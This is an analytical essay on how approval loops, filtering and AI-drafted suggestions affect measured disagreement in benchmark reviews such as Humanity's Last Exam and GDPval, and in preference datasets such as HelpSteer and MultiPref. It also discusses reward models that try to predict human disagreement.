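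Two annotators can disagree because one marks the start of a fight a second later than the other, or because one sees a fight and the other sees friends playing. Losing disagreements about timing does little harm, so Gutiérrez and colleagues measured the two kinds separately.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per video | 190 seconds | 146 seconds |
| Agreement between annotators, corrected for chance | 0.62 | 0.67 |
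| Spread of start times | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread of end times | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variance in the number of events marked | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| Variety of event labels (entropy) | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Variety of normal/abnormal labels (entropy) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

With suggestions, the spread of start times fell by 27% and of end times by 42%, while the variety of labels hardly changed. Annotators differed more in how many events they marked. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly helped people place boundaries. The editing records support this conclusion, because annotators left only 24% of the suggested events unchanged, relabelled about half, and reversed the normal/abnormal judgment on 32%.

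This is reassuring, but the study measures variety by entropy, which depends on how evenly the labels are spread and ignores which labels they are. If 70% of annotators call a scene normal without help and 30% do so after seeing the AI's suggestion, the entropy is the same, although most people's judgment may have reversed. Gutiérrez and colleagues also calculated entropy over 25-second blocks of video, which can hide short events, and had only about three annotators for each version of a video. They say their study is too small to rule out subtle anchoring.

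Some of the results hint that annotators gave way to the AI. No annotator deleted any suggested event. They changed the AI's descriptions, sometimes completely, but kept an event in each place the AI had suggested one. In 25 of the 30 videos, the finished segments also scored as more coherent on an image model from the same family as the one that made the suggestions. That could mean that the boundaries were cleaner or that annotators had drifted towards the model's way of dividing up a scene.

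An AI that drafts the item can thus influence every reviewer in the same direction before the first vote. Their first-round votes would still be independent in that nobody had seen a colleague's judgment, but the same draft would have anchored them all. To detect this, a team could have some reviewers answer the question before seeing the draft, as the *DataSpace* reviewers do.

Pre-screening acts even earlier, because it determines which items reviewers can disagree about. Munir and colleagues cite a case study by Hong and colleagues (2024) in which an automatic filter for image data removed material about LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates than other material. Even a fully independent panel can't object to such removals, because it never sees the removed items.

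An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or risk losing pay, so those pressures won't make it give way, but people may give way to it. Task writers for the *Continual Learning Exam* have to satisfy the AI reviewer before any human reviewer votes. If a writer thinks the AI is wrong but changes the task anyway to get it through, the two human reviewers won't see that there was a disagreement. The Office Comprehension Benchmark handles this better, because an expert can keep a statement that the model has flagged.

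### Learning something from a good reason

One fair defense of approval loops is that reviewers are supposed to change their minds when they hear a good reason. If Ames had shown Cole a prescribing guideline that covered exactly this patient, and Cole had then approved the answer, it would be unreasonable to keep counting Cole as a dissenter, because the first-round vote would record what Cole thought before learning something relevant. The Codenames players judged much better after discussion than before, and keeping their first answers would have meant keeping 28 wrong ones.

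This is right about questions whose answers people can demonstrate to each other, as in much benchmark work. For these questions, the final votes can be better evidence of correctness than the first votes. They still don't measure support, because Cole has heard Ames's reason and other doctors haven't. Unless somebody writes that reason into the item or its instructions, another doctor may raise Cole's objection, even if it's mistaken.

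It is harder to tell whether reviewers in a particular loop learned something or gave way. Asking people why they changed their answers helps, but the findings depend on the categories used to sort their reasons. Chen and colleagues sorted the reasons in the chat transcripts and attributed 79% of the changed answers about sentences, and 55% of those about puzzles, to a convincing argument. Their other two categories were learning the rules and agreeing on what a concept meant, so none covered workers who gave way because they were tired of arguing.

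Someone who has learned a rule should be able to apply it to the next case without help. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving workers new questions to answer alone. On the sentence task, workers who had discussed earlier questions got 73.9% right, those who had read counterarguments got 69.3%, and those who had done neither got 66.7%. We would expect this order if discussion teaches people something, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and the test had only four questions. A dataset team could run a larger version with little effort by looking at how Cole votes on later, similar answers. If Cole approves them on first reading, Cole has probably accepted the reason. If Cole rejects each one at first and then approves it in the third round, the reason probably isn't what changes Cole's vote.

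Another test is whether bad reasons persuade reviewers as well as good ones. A team could take practice items with known faults, send dissenters a weak reply to their objections, and count how many then approve. The early *MicroTalk* prototype did something like this by accident, and its workers did badly.

The most direct measurement would be to send some rejected drafts back with no real change. Suppose a team repairs a random 100 of its 200 rejected items, changes only the punctuation in the other 100, and returns them all. If the dissenters approve 80 of the repaired items and 30 of the others, about 30 of the 80 approvals would probably have come without a repair, and the repairs account for the remaining 50. The team would also learn how often dissenters concede, a rate the earlier model had to assume.

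Not all of the 30 would be cases of giving way, because some dissenters would notice on a second reading that they had misread the item. The team could ask the dissenters what changed their minds, provided the possible answers included "nothing, but I can live with it".

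## Does disagreement return when approved items are checked again?

If dissenters approved an item that was never fixed, other reviewers should raise the same objections when they check the finished version. Later re-checks of benchmarks come closest to testing this directly, although the people who ran them were looking for faulty items rather than dropped objections.

### Five minutes per question

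Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark that AI developers widely use to compare models. It has 2,500 very hard academic questions, each meant to have one clear answer that specialists would accept. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). They first tested their questions on several leading AI models and, with few exceptions, could submit only those the models got wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review.

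In the first round, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees scored each question and suggested changes, and the contributor revised it. In the second round, the organisers and some of the best first-round reviewers saw the earlier feedback and scored the questions again, and the organisers decided which to approve. Contributors had good reasons to satisfy their reviewers, because an accepted question made them co-authors and the best 550 questions won prizes totalling $500,000.

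The instructions estimated three to five minutes per review, and reviewers could skip checking an answer if doing so would take more than five. A chemist can tell in that time whether a question is clear and hard, but often not whether its answer is right, so many approvals probably didn't cover the answer. If an auditor later disputes such an answer, the disagreement is new rather than one the loop hid, because no reviewer had checked the answer closely enough to dispute it.

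The test against AI models also let wrong answers through. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one counts as having failed, so nearly every question with a wrong answer passes. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer. Those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. (Some attempts were probably repeated tries at the same question, so this is only an illustration.)

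### One dissenter or several

Phan and colleagues ran two main audits before release. In each, experts from leading US research universities examined 200 questions, and each question's author could reply to any disagreement. After the first audit, the team looked for features that imprecise questions shared, such as open-ended wording or answers that depended on rounding, and removed or revised similar questions. The second audit used 200 new questions, so it tested the cleaned benchmark and not just the repairs. The expert disagreement rate was 15.4%, or about 385 of the 2,500 questions if that rate held across the benchmark. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

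A further review covered only biology, chemistry and health. The proposal for it came from outside the project, apparently from an audit that the research organisation FutureHouse published in July 2025. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with published literature.

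| Check | Questions | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second audit, Phan and colleagues | 200 from all subjects | Disagreement after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| Subset review, Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement after several reviews and the author's reply | About 18% |
| The same subset review | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one reviewer dissented | 25% |
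| FutureHouse, as reported by The Decoder | Biology and chemistry | Answer incorrect or misleading, judged by the literature | About 29% |

The 18% and the 25% describe the same reviews. Of every 25 questions that drew a dissent, about seven were cleared after the other reviewers and the author gave their views. Phan and colleagues give a good reason: one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. But some reviewers may have deferred to an author who knew the subject better, and the percentages don't show how often each happened.

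The replies also could only lower the count, because authors replied only to disagreements. A reply could correct a reviewer who had wrongly doubted a question, but nobody rechecked any question that every reviewer had wrongly passed.

The counting rule matters more when dissent is scattered across questions than when it is concentrated on a few. If three reviewers each independently had a 9% chance of dissenting on any question, about 25% of questions would draw at least one dissent (1 − 0.91³), but only about 2% would draw two or more. In the HLE subset, the stricter count was still 18%. The comparison is rough because the final judgment wasn't a simple majority vote, but it suggests that dissent was concentrated on particular questions and didn't come only from occasional reviewer mistakes.

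The counting rule also explains most of the gap between the project's 18% and FutureHouse's 29%. Phan and colleagues say that counting a single dissenter is close to what FutureHouse's audit did, and by that rule their own figure is 25%. Sampling or the standard of evidence could account for the other four points. HLE deliberately includes questions based on contributors' own experiments, whose answers may be right even if no publication supports them.

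If the replies were sound, the lower figure better estimates how many of the benchmark's answers are wrong. The higher figure is closer to how many a new panel would dispute on first reading. Neither figure measures the share of experts who would reject an average question, because the single-dissenter rule counts a question once whether one reviewer in five disputes it or all five do.

One of the project's checks was also a loop. Students from leading US universities fully solved a sample of questions, and the organisers, authors and auditors passed each suspected error back and forth until they agreed.

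### Checking all 2,500 questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the whole benchmark again for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They judged each question, answer and explanation separately, because a clear question with a correct answer can still have a gap in its explanation.

In the first stage, outside specialists checked each part, and several AI models made eight attempts at each question. Alibaba's own experts then weighed the evidence and kept a question unchanged only if they had positive grounds for thinking both the question and the answer were sound. In total, 668 questions passed.

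The second stage dealt with questions that looked faulty but repairable. Two teams of experts worked separately on each question, with instructions to preserve what it was meant to test. AI models suggested further repairs, and the internal experts chose a version or combined several. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 went into a published "uncertain" set, with labels for the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it.

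Many repairs changed only the explanation, which the usual scoring ignores, so it would be wrong to conclude that 73% of HLE was faulty. GPT-5.2's scores give an estimate of the share of questions whose wording or answer changed. Its accuracy rose by 38.04 percentage points on those questions, from 14% to 52%, and by 9.95 points on the full benchmark. Scores on the other questions shouldn't move, so the changed ones must make up about 26% of the total (9.95/38.04). The other models' scores give similar results. The scores cover only questions without images, and some of the changes just corrected notation.

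For the seven models in the main results table, all current in early 2026, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on the changed questions and by 8 to 12 points overall, and their ranking stayed the same. Their confidence also became a better indicator of whether they were right, as we would expect if some of their confident "mistakes" had been correct answers marked against a faulty key.

The rise in scores doesn't prove that every repair was right, because AI models took part in the repairs. If experts favoured an answer that several models shared, similar models would score higher even if that answer was wrong. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' agreement as a clue and left the decision to people, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

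The repaired questions were also slightly or considerably easier than the benchmark as a whole, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 got 52% of them right, compared with 43% of the full corrected set. This could be another sign of influence from the models. But it would also happen if the original filter had admitted fairly easy questions because their reference answers were wrong, so that models were marked wrong even when they answered correctly.

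Like HLE's own review, both stages end in adjudication, here by the internal experts. Two teams repaired each question separately, which made it possible to measure disagreement, but Zhai and colleagues don't report how often the teams arrived at the same answer. The count of 1,143 repaired questions doesn't separate cases where both teams made the same correction from cases where an adjudicator had to choose.

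The uncertain set of 689 questions is more informative, but its size can't serve as an estimate of persistent disagreement. Questions went there if they needed unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside source or more specialised knowledge, or if the experts still disagreed, and the paper doesn't give a count for each reason. The size also depends on the project's scope, because the second stage concentrated on mathematics and the sciences, where experts can check answers most reliably, and sent questions from more subjective fields to the uncertain set.

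### Agreeing on the task but not on the work

*GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, is a different kind of test because its tasks rarely have a single right answer. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a report or a set of slides, come from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people from each occupation write the tasks based on their own work. Each task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, with revisions in between.

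For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared finished pieces of work without being told which came from a person and which from an AI model. One comparison often took more than an hour. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time.

Reviewers may still have been right to approve the tasks. The experts gave the 220 tasks an average quality score of 4.47 out of 5, and no task averaged below 3.18. The 71% is about the work done for those tasks, and people who agree that a task is clear and realistic can still disagree about which of two results is better.

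Still, how much the experts differ matters because the benchmark's scores come from those comparisons. How far 71% agreement exceeds chance depends partly on how ties are counted. With two equally likely verdicts, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.42. With three equally likely verdicts, including a tie, chance agreement would be 33% and kappa would be 0.57.

A second group of experts later reviewed work by OpenAI's GPT-5 that a first expert had judged worse than a human's. They could rate it catastrophic, bad, or acceptable but weaker, or they could disagree with the first expert and say the AI's work was better. They chose the last option in 23% of the ratings. The options revealed the first verdict, which might have discouraged these experts from contradicting it. But they reviewed only GPT-5's losses, and a second look would probably have reversed some of its wins too,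 so correcting only the losses would unfairly favor GPT-5.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from different priorities. Graders considered style and layout as well as accuracy. GPT-5 was particularly good at following instructions and calculating correctly but often lost because of its formatting, while Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance. Two accountants could read the same two files carefully and choose differently because one cares most about correct figures and the other about a presentable spreadsheet. Revising the task would not change that unless the new version told them how to weigh accuracy against presentation.

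### Errors, ambiguity and lasting disagreement

In HLE, most of the faults that experts found in the answers look like errors that the first review missed. Incorrect answers were the most common answer fault that Zhai and colleagues repaired, making up about 70% to 97% of the total, depending on the subject. One answer, a general formula in algebraic geometry, failed when somebody worked out small cases. A chemistry question used the wrong molecular masses, so no solution could satisfy it. A specialist with enough time could have caught either error in the first review.

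Other faults were ambiguities. In physics, unclear or contradictory wording accounted for 57% of the faults in the questions themselves, though physics had few faults in total. In computer science, nearly all were faulty notation or terminology. Phan and colleagues also report that auditors misunderstood some multiple-choice questions. These questions asked for the most plausible option, but auditors looked for a perfect answer, and the team had to explain what was intended.

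It isn't always obvious where error ends and interpretation begins. One HLE question was about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up language models in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it piece by piece. The question asked what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips handle the two steps with slightly different routines and the resulting probabilities don't match exactly. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 1. In theory the acceptance rate is

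r = min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the checking model and the drafting model give to the same piece of text. If the models are identical, the ratio is 1.

That is correct about the algorithm. But an engineer who has seen the rate fall slightly below 1 on real hardware could defend the original answer. The disagreement is about whether the question concerns the theory or the running program, and the adjudicators chose the theory. The fault count lists the case as an incorrect answer, so that category includes at least one dispute that better wording might have resolved.

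Persistent disagreement is the hardest kind to find in these re-checks, because none of them involved asking reviewers again after giving them the missing facts. The unresolved disputes among HLE-Verified's uncertain questions may be examples, as may many of the split verdicts in *GDPval*. Phan and colleagues defend their own figures by noting that the HealthBench doctors often disagreed too, but those doctors were judging AI responses, while HLE's auditors were checking answers that were supposed to be indisputable.

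Disagreement does appear when people check approved items again, but these audits don't show that it is the same disagreement earlier reviewers had. Showing this would require matching each auditor's objection to one that an earlier reviewer had raised and dropped.

### Before and after the loop

The evidence lacks a comparison in which a fresh blind panel judges the same items as they were before and after the loop, though a few studies come close. In *QISCIT* (2025), a test of students' understanding of quantum information, a panel of experts answered the questions and rated their validity in a second round. One question had been revised after the first round, but only 64% of the experts answered it correctly and its validity rating was 0.73, compared with an average of 0.95, so the researchers dropped it. They could see that the revision hadn't worked because they measured how many experts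 answered correctly instead of asking whether everyone was now satisfied.

A closer match is a medical education study by Iembo and colleagues (2026), which Moore and Diana (2026) review in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*. The study compared 36 exam questions with versions revised with the help of ChatGPT. Ten outside evaluators found no significant overall difference between the two sets, but four of the study's authors, who had first practised applying the criteria together, preferred the revisions.

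We would expect this pattern if insiders overrate their own repairs. But as Moore and Diana note, the authors differed from the outsiders in training as well as involvement, so practice may have helped them notice real improvements. With only 36 pairs, the outsiders could also have missed a modest effect. And the questions hadn't been through a loop that stopped only at unanimous approval.

Revisions can also do harm. Moore and Diana describe a trial in which an AI system revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revised questions free of flaws, but only 14 still tested what they were supposed to. Moore and Diana recommend that researchers keep both versions and ask blinded judges whether a revision removed the intended fault without adding another.

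To test an approval loop, a team could take 100 items that drew an objection in the first round and give the original and approved versions to new reviewers. Each reviewer would see only one version of an item, without knowing which. If an item has an answer key, reviewers would answer the question before seeing the key.

| Support for the first draft | Support for the final version | Likely explanation |
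|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The revision repaired the item |
| Low | Low | The dissenters gave way, or a reason persuaded them that never reached the item |
| High | High | The first objection was one that few others share |
| High | Low | The revision introduced a fault |

Showing the panel only the final versions and comparing its votes with the first-round votes would exaggerate the benefit of the revisions, although it would take less work. Suppose 80% of reviewers would approve each item, and two reviewers vote on it. There is a 36% chance that at least one objects. Among items sent back for that reason, the average first-round approval is only 44%, because the team has selected items that happened to draw objections. A new panel would approve them 80% of the time even if nobody had changed a word, and the team would wrongly attribute the 36-point gain to its revisions.

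An average over all the items wouldn't be enough either. If support rose from 60% to 74%, every item might have improved a little, or 40 of 100 items might have risen to 95% while support for the other 60 stayed the same, with their dissenters now recorded as approving. To tell these cases apart, the team needs enough votes to judge each item separately, perhaps ten per version.

Ten votes on each of the two versions of 100 items makes 2,000 judgments. At five minutes each, that is about 167 hours of expert time, which a well-funded project could afford. If each judgment took an hour or more, as a *GDPval* comparison does, the total would be at least 2,000 hours, and the team might have to use fewer items.

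To find out which disagreements persist, the team could then show each person who still objects the relevant fact or the intended reading of the instructions, and ask once more in private.

The original and repaired versions of the HLE questions are both public, so new specialists could test Alibaba's repairs by judging the two versions blind. Testing HLE's own review would also require contributors' first drafts and the first-round scores. Reviewers could mark a question "unsure" if they weren't convinced that the answer was right. If the questions they marked were also the ones that auditors later disputed, that would be good evidence that the final approvals had hidden doubts reviewers already had.

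## How often do people disagree about AI responses, and do reward models notice?

Most published preference datasets, which developers use to train reward models, don't rely on approval loops. Their makers collect several independent judgments of each AI response or pair of responses, then settle them by vote, filter them or pool them. No annotator has to change an answer, so the original records still contain the disagreement. But filtering can make the released dataset look as unanimous as one produced by an approval loop.

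Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe such a filter in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The team, mostly from NVIDIA, had three to five annotators compare two responses to the same prompt on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, to discourage neutral votes. For each pair, the team kept the three votes closest to one another and dropped the pair if even these were more than two points apart. If five people vote −3, −2, 2, 2 and 3, for example, the team keeps 2, 2 and 3. The pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the second response, although two of the five preferred the first.

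The team also left out pairs whose average rounded to zero. Together, the two rules ensure that all the retained votes in each remaining pair favour the same response. Three votes within two points of one another can favour different responses only if each is −1 or 1, and then their average rounds to zero. No annotator changed a vote, but the rules removed about 30% of the pairs and raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

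In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply nearly the same rules to a newer dataset of 40,476 pairs. They report a kappa of 0.890 and attribute it partly to the filtering. They say wide disagreement suggests that a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. The first kind of disagreement is persistent and the second is resolvable, but the filter doesn't distinguish between them.

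### Adding annotators until three agree

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected its ratings with the procedure closest to a loop. Three annotators rated how helpful each response was, from 0 to 4. If their ratings differed by more than two points, the team recruited two more people and kept the three ratings that agreed best.

If half of all people would rate a response 4 and the other half would rate it 1, the first three raters will agree only a quarter of the time, so the team will usually ask two more. At least three of the five raters will always give the same rating. The rule is therefore least able to detect clean splits between two ratings. Real ratings are more scattered than this, and the team still dropped about 10% of its samples for disagreement.

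At least two people then reviewed each annotation, and the annotation company removed the work of people who it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. In all, the project excluded about half of its annotations. Keeping three ratings per sample, out of an average of 3.41, on 90% of the samples would exclude only about a fifth of the ratings, so most of the exclusions came from other steps. If Cole from the ibuprofen example had worked on this project, the company might have removed all of Cole's ratings.

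Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during collection and to 0.791 after the final filter. The team clarified its guidelines for difficult cases along the way, which may have resolved some real confusion. The published figures don't show how much of the rise came from clearer guidelines and how much from discarding ratings.

Loops are more natural where people write something a reviewer can send back. Developers train models on demonstrations (answers people write for a model to imitate), AI responses that people have corrected, and scores from written rubrics. Annotators wrote 5.9% of the responses in HelpSteer2, or about 1,260, but the account of where the responses came from includes no history of drafts or rejections. The Office Comprehension Benchmark discloses more about how its grading checklists, which are used for testing, were revised. If a developer used a similar checklist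 as a reward, the model would learn to satisfy whichever definition the experts had settled on, such as the one for "attack surface".

### Putting the dissent back

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets whose makers had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses and marked a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response separately, so Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the ratings, counting a difference of one point as slight and two or more as significant. They also restored the high-disagreement samples that the original release had left out.

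They call a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. They call it substantially diverging if annotators on both sides had significant preferences.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
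| Substantially diverging pairs | 11% | 15% |

Some of the difference between 39% and 24% probably comes from the methods. People who rate responses separately may give both the same score even if they prefer one. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal. Splits also become more common with more annotators. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will split 48% of the time and four will split 59%.

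Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, reanalysed both datasets and found opposing votes on 45.6% of MultiPref pairs. Their count includes pairs where annotators on both sides had only a slight preference, which probably explains why it exceeds 39%. In HelpSteer2, they found that 24.3% of individual responses had received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. This is a share of responses, so it isn't comparable to the 24% of pairs that diverged. Because the reanalysis uses the same people's votes, it can't show whether other annotators would disagree as often. HelpSteer3-Preference, with more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries, could provide a better replication, but its kappa of 0.890 was calculated on the votes left after filtering.

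Some disagreements may also be accidental. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four annotators, because a lone dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button. It suggests that two random mistakes might be 100 times less likely than one. With three annotators, that is about right if each makes a mistake 1% of the time, but if each does so 5% of the time, two mistakes are only 19 times less likely than one. In HelpSteer2, requiring four annotators also favors items with disagreement, because the team recruited extra people when the first three disagreed.

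Other votes may not reflect any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, to weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to answers from people who had no preference. Someone who doesn't care which of two recipes is better will still pick one if the form requires it. Counting such a vote as dissent overstates how much people disagree.

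### What people disagreed about

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them into ten categories by cause. A pair could belong to several categories.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
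| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One 356-word response lists factors to consider, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither is wrong, and annotators who disagree about which is better may want different amounts of advice.

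Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotators' errors. The table supports this less directly than it seems to. Its "errors" are mistakes in the AI's response, which one annotator may miss or judge differently from another. It has no category for an annotator who misread a response or clicked the wrong button. If somebody did that on the necklace question, a researcher looking at the two responses would probably attribute the disagreement to their length.

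The shares are also rough estimates. The researchers developed the categories on 100 pairs from each dataset, then tested their agreement on 50 more and got a kappa of just under 0.6. If the 24% for errors is based on 100 pairs, its margin of error is about eight percentage points.

Even so, the table gives a rough idea of how much disagreement revision could resolve. At most 34% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 46% in HelpSteer2 had an unclear request that someone could clarify or a faulty response that someone could correct, and some of those would remain contested for other reasons. Correcting the response would also defeat the purpose of a preference dataset, because the response is what people are supposed to judge.

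### Large rewards for contested answers

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 pairs that weren't in the training data. The gap between the two responses' rewards should be large when nearly everyone prefers the higher-scoring response and small when people disagree.

They trained two standard kinds of model. A regression model predicts the rating a response would get, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two responses' rewards into the probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one. They trained each once on combined labels and once on every annotator's individual label.

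The regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings gave an average gap of 1.57 points between the two responses in a pair when annotators agreed. The average gap was 1.22 for diverging pairs, 1.34 for substantially diverging pairs, and 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The gap was therefore somewhat smaller for contested pairs, but it was larger when people disagreed strongly than when they disagreed in general.

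This may happen because two responses that people strongly disagree about often look very different. For example, one complies and the other refuses, or one is seven times as long as the other. A reward model that has learned which features people usually prefer will give one of them a much higher reward. Two responses that people call a tie are more likely to resemble each other.

Training on every label made the Bradley-Terry models less confident whether or not annotators agreed. For MultiPref, the average probability they gave to their favoured response fell from 79% to 67% when annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% when most called the pair a tie. Zhang and colleagues still found that the predictions for diverging pairs resembled those for agreed preferences.

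AI judges, which read two responses and choose a winner, behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed and 73.8% of those on which they diverged. Choosing a winner when people disagree can penalise a model for following a defensible policy. WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, also uses an AI judge. Of the 50 prompts that Zhang and colleagues identified as most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge favoured complying every time. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge favoured the other response in five of them.

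### Predicting how much people will disagree

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, with no separate measure of how much people will disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues built models that predict a distribution of rewards instead. One version predicts an average and a spread for each response. The difference between two responses' rewards then also has a distribution, which the researchers divided into ranges. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the averages and spreads until the predicted share of each category matches the annotators' votes.

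Another version, for HelpSteer2, predicts the share of annotators who will give a response each score from 1 to 5. To detect disagreement, it multiplies the predicted shares of ones and fives. The product is 0.09 when both shares are 30%, but only 0.015 when the share of ones drops to 5%.

Zhang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen contested pair than to a randomly chosen uncontested one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose two contested pairs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three uncontested pairs score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The first contested pair scores higher than all three uncontested pairs and the second scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

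| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share of each score | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The standard models did slightly worse than guessing. The best distributional models improved AUROC by about 0.16 on both datasets. On MultiPref, the average-and-spread model achieved this without losing accuracy (the share of annotators' preferences that a model predicts correctly). On HelpSteer2, the better detector was a little less accurate.

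An AUROC of 0.648 is still modest. People diverge substantially on about 150 of every 1,000 HelpSteer2 pairs. Suppose the detector's scores for contested and uncontested pairs follow bell curves of equal width, and a team sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags 20% of the uncontested pairs. The detector would then flag about 57 of the 150 contested pairs, miss the other 93, and wrongly flag 170 uncontested pairs. That could help a team decide which pairs to show to more people, but it can't replace a record of the votes.

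The newer model in *Diffusion Reward Models* gradually turns random noise into a possible reward. Repeating this many times produces a distribution, which can have several peaks because the model doesn't assume that ratings follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues found separate peaks for 55.5% of the HelpSteer2 responses whose human helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points, and for 37.6% of those with closer ratings. Used as a yes-or-no detector of disagreement, the presence of separate peaks would have an AUROC of about 0.59.

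A reward distribution can be useful even if it doesn't match people's disagreement closely. On one benchmark, skipping the 30% of comparisons the model was least certain about raised its accuracy on helpfulness from 80.8% to 88.1%. But a model can be uncertain because it lacks information, even when people agree on the answer.

### Acceptable to most people, but not the winner

These datasets mostly show which response people preferred, but not whether they would have accepted the other one. Suppose 100 people compare two responses and 60 choose A. They might all find both responses acceptable and have only mild preferences, or the 40 who chose B might think A is harmful. A forced choice gives 60 to 40 in both cases, but asking whether each response is acceptable would give A 100 approvals in the first case and at most 60 in the second.

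In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked the separate question in Malaysia. They illustrate the problem with the year of the country's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Either year could be acceptable, depending on what the person means by "Malaysia".

The study had 20 participants from several ethnic groups and 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three AI responses as acceptable or not and gave a reason. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had approval from two or more judges. A system that kept only the most approved response would discard the others. In one case, all three judges accepted practical advice about using Malay in a private company, and two also accepted a response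 about the language's role in national identity.

The 79% figure depends heavily on the approval threshold. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgment independently had a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would have at least two responses with majority approval, almost exactly what the study found. If approval must be unanimous, the figure falls to 21.5%, compared with about 18% by chance. The 79% therefore shows mainly that participants were fairly easy to satisfy.

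With three judges per prompt, a single person can decide whether a response has majority support. Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their 321 evaluations, and this result is more robust because it doesn't depend on any majority rule. But the instructions told them that there was no single correct answer, and the researchers chose prompts on which values were likely to differ. The AI models were supposed to write responses that agreed, disagreed or took a balanced position, but on sensitive subjects they sometimes all gave cautious answers, and similar answers are easier to accept together.

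Chua and colleagues also report that choosing one winner per prompt made response A look dominant, with 57 wins to B's 36 and C's 14, although B had the most approvals overall. But 44 of the prompts had a tie for first place, so the tie-breaking rule could account for much of A's lead.

Forced choices can mislead even when the question is yes or no. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the answers raters consider reasonable from the one they select when they must choose. Suppose 40% of people think a comment is toxic, 20% think it isn't, and 40% think either answer is reasonable. If the last group splits evenly, 60% of people answer "toxic". If they all give the writer the benefit of the doubt, 60% answer "not toxic", even though nobody's opinion of the comment has changed.

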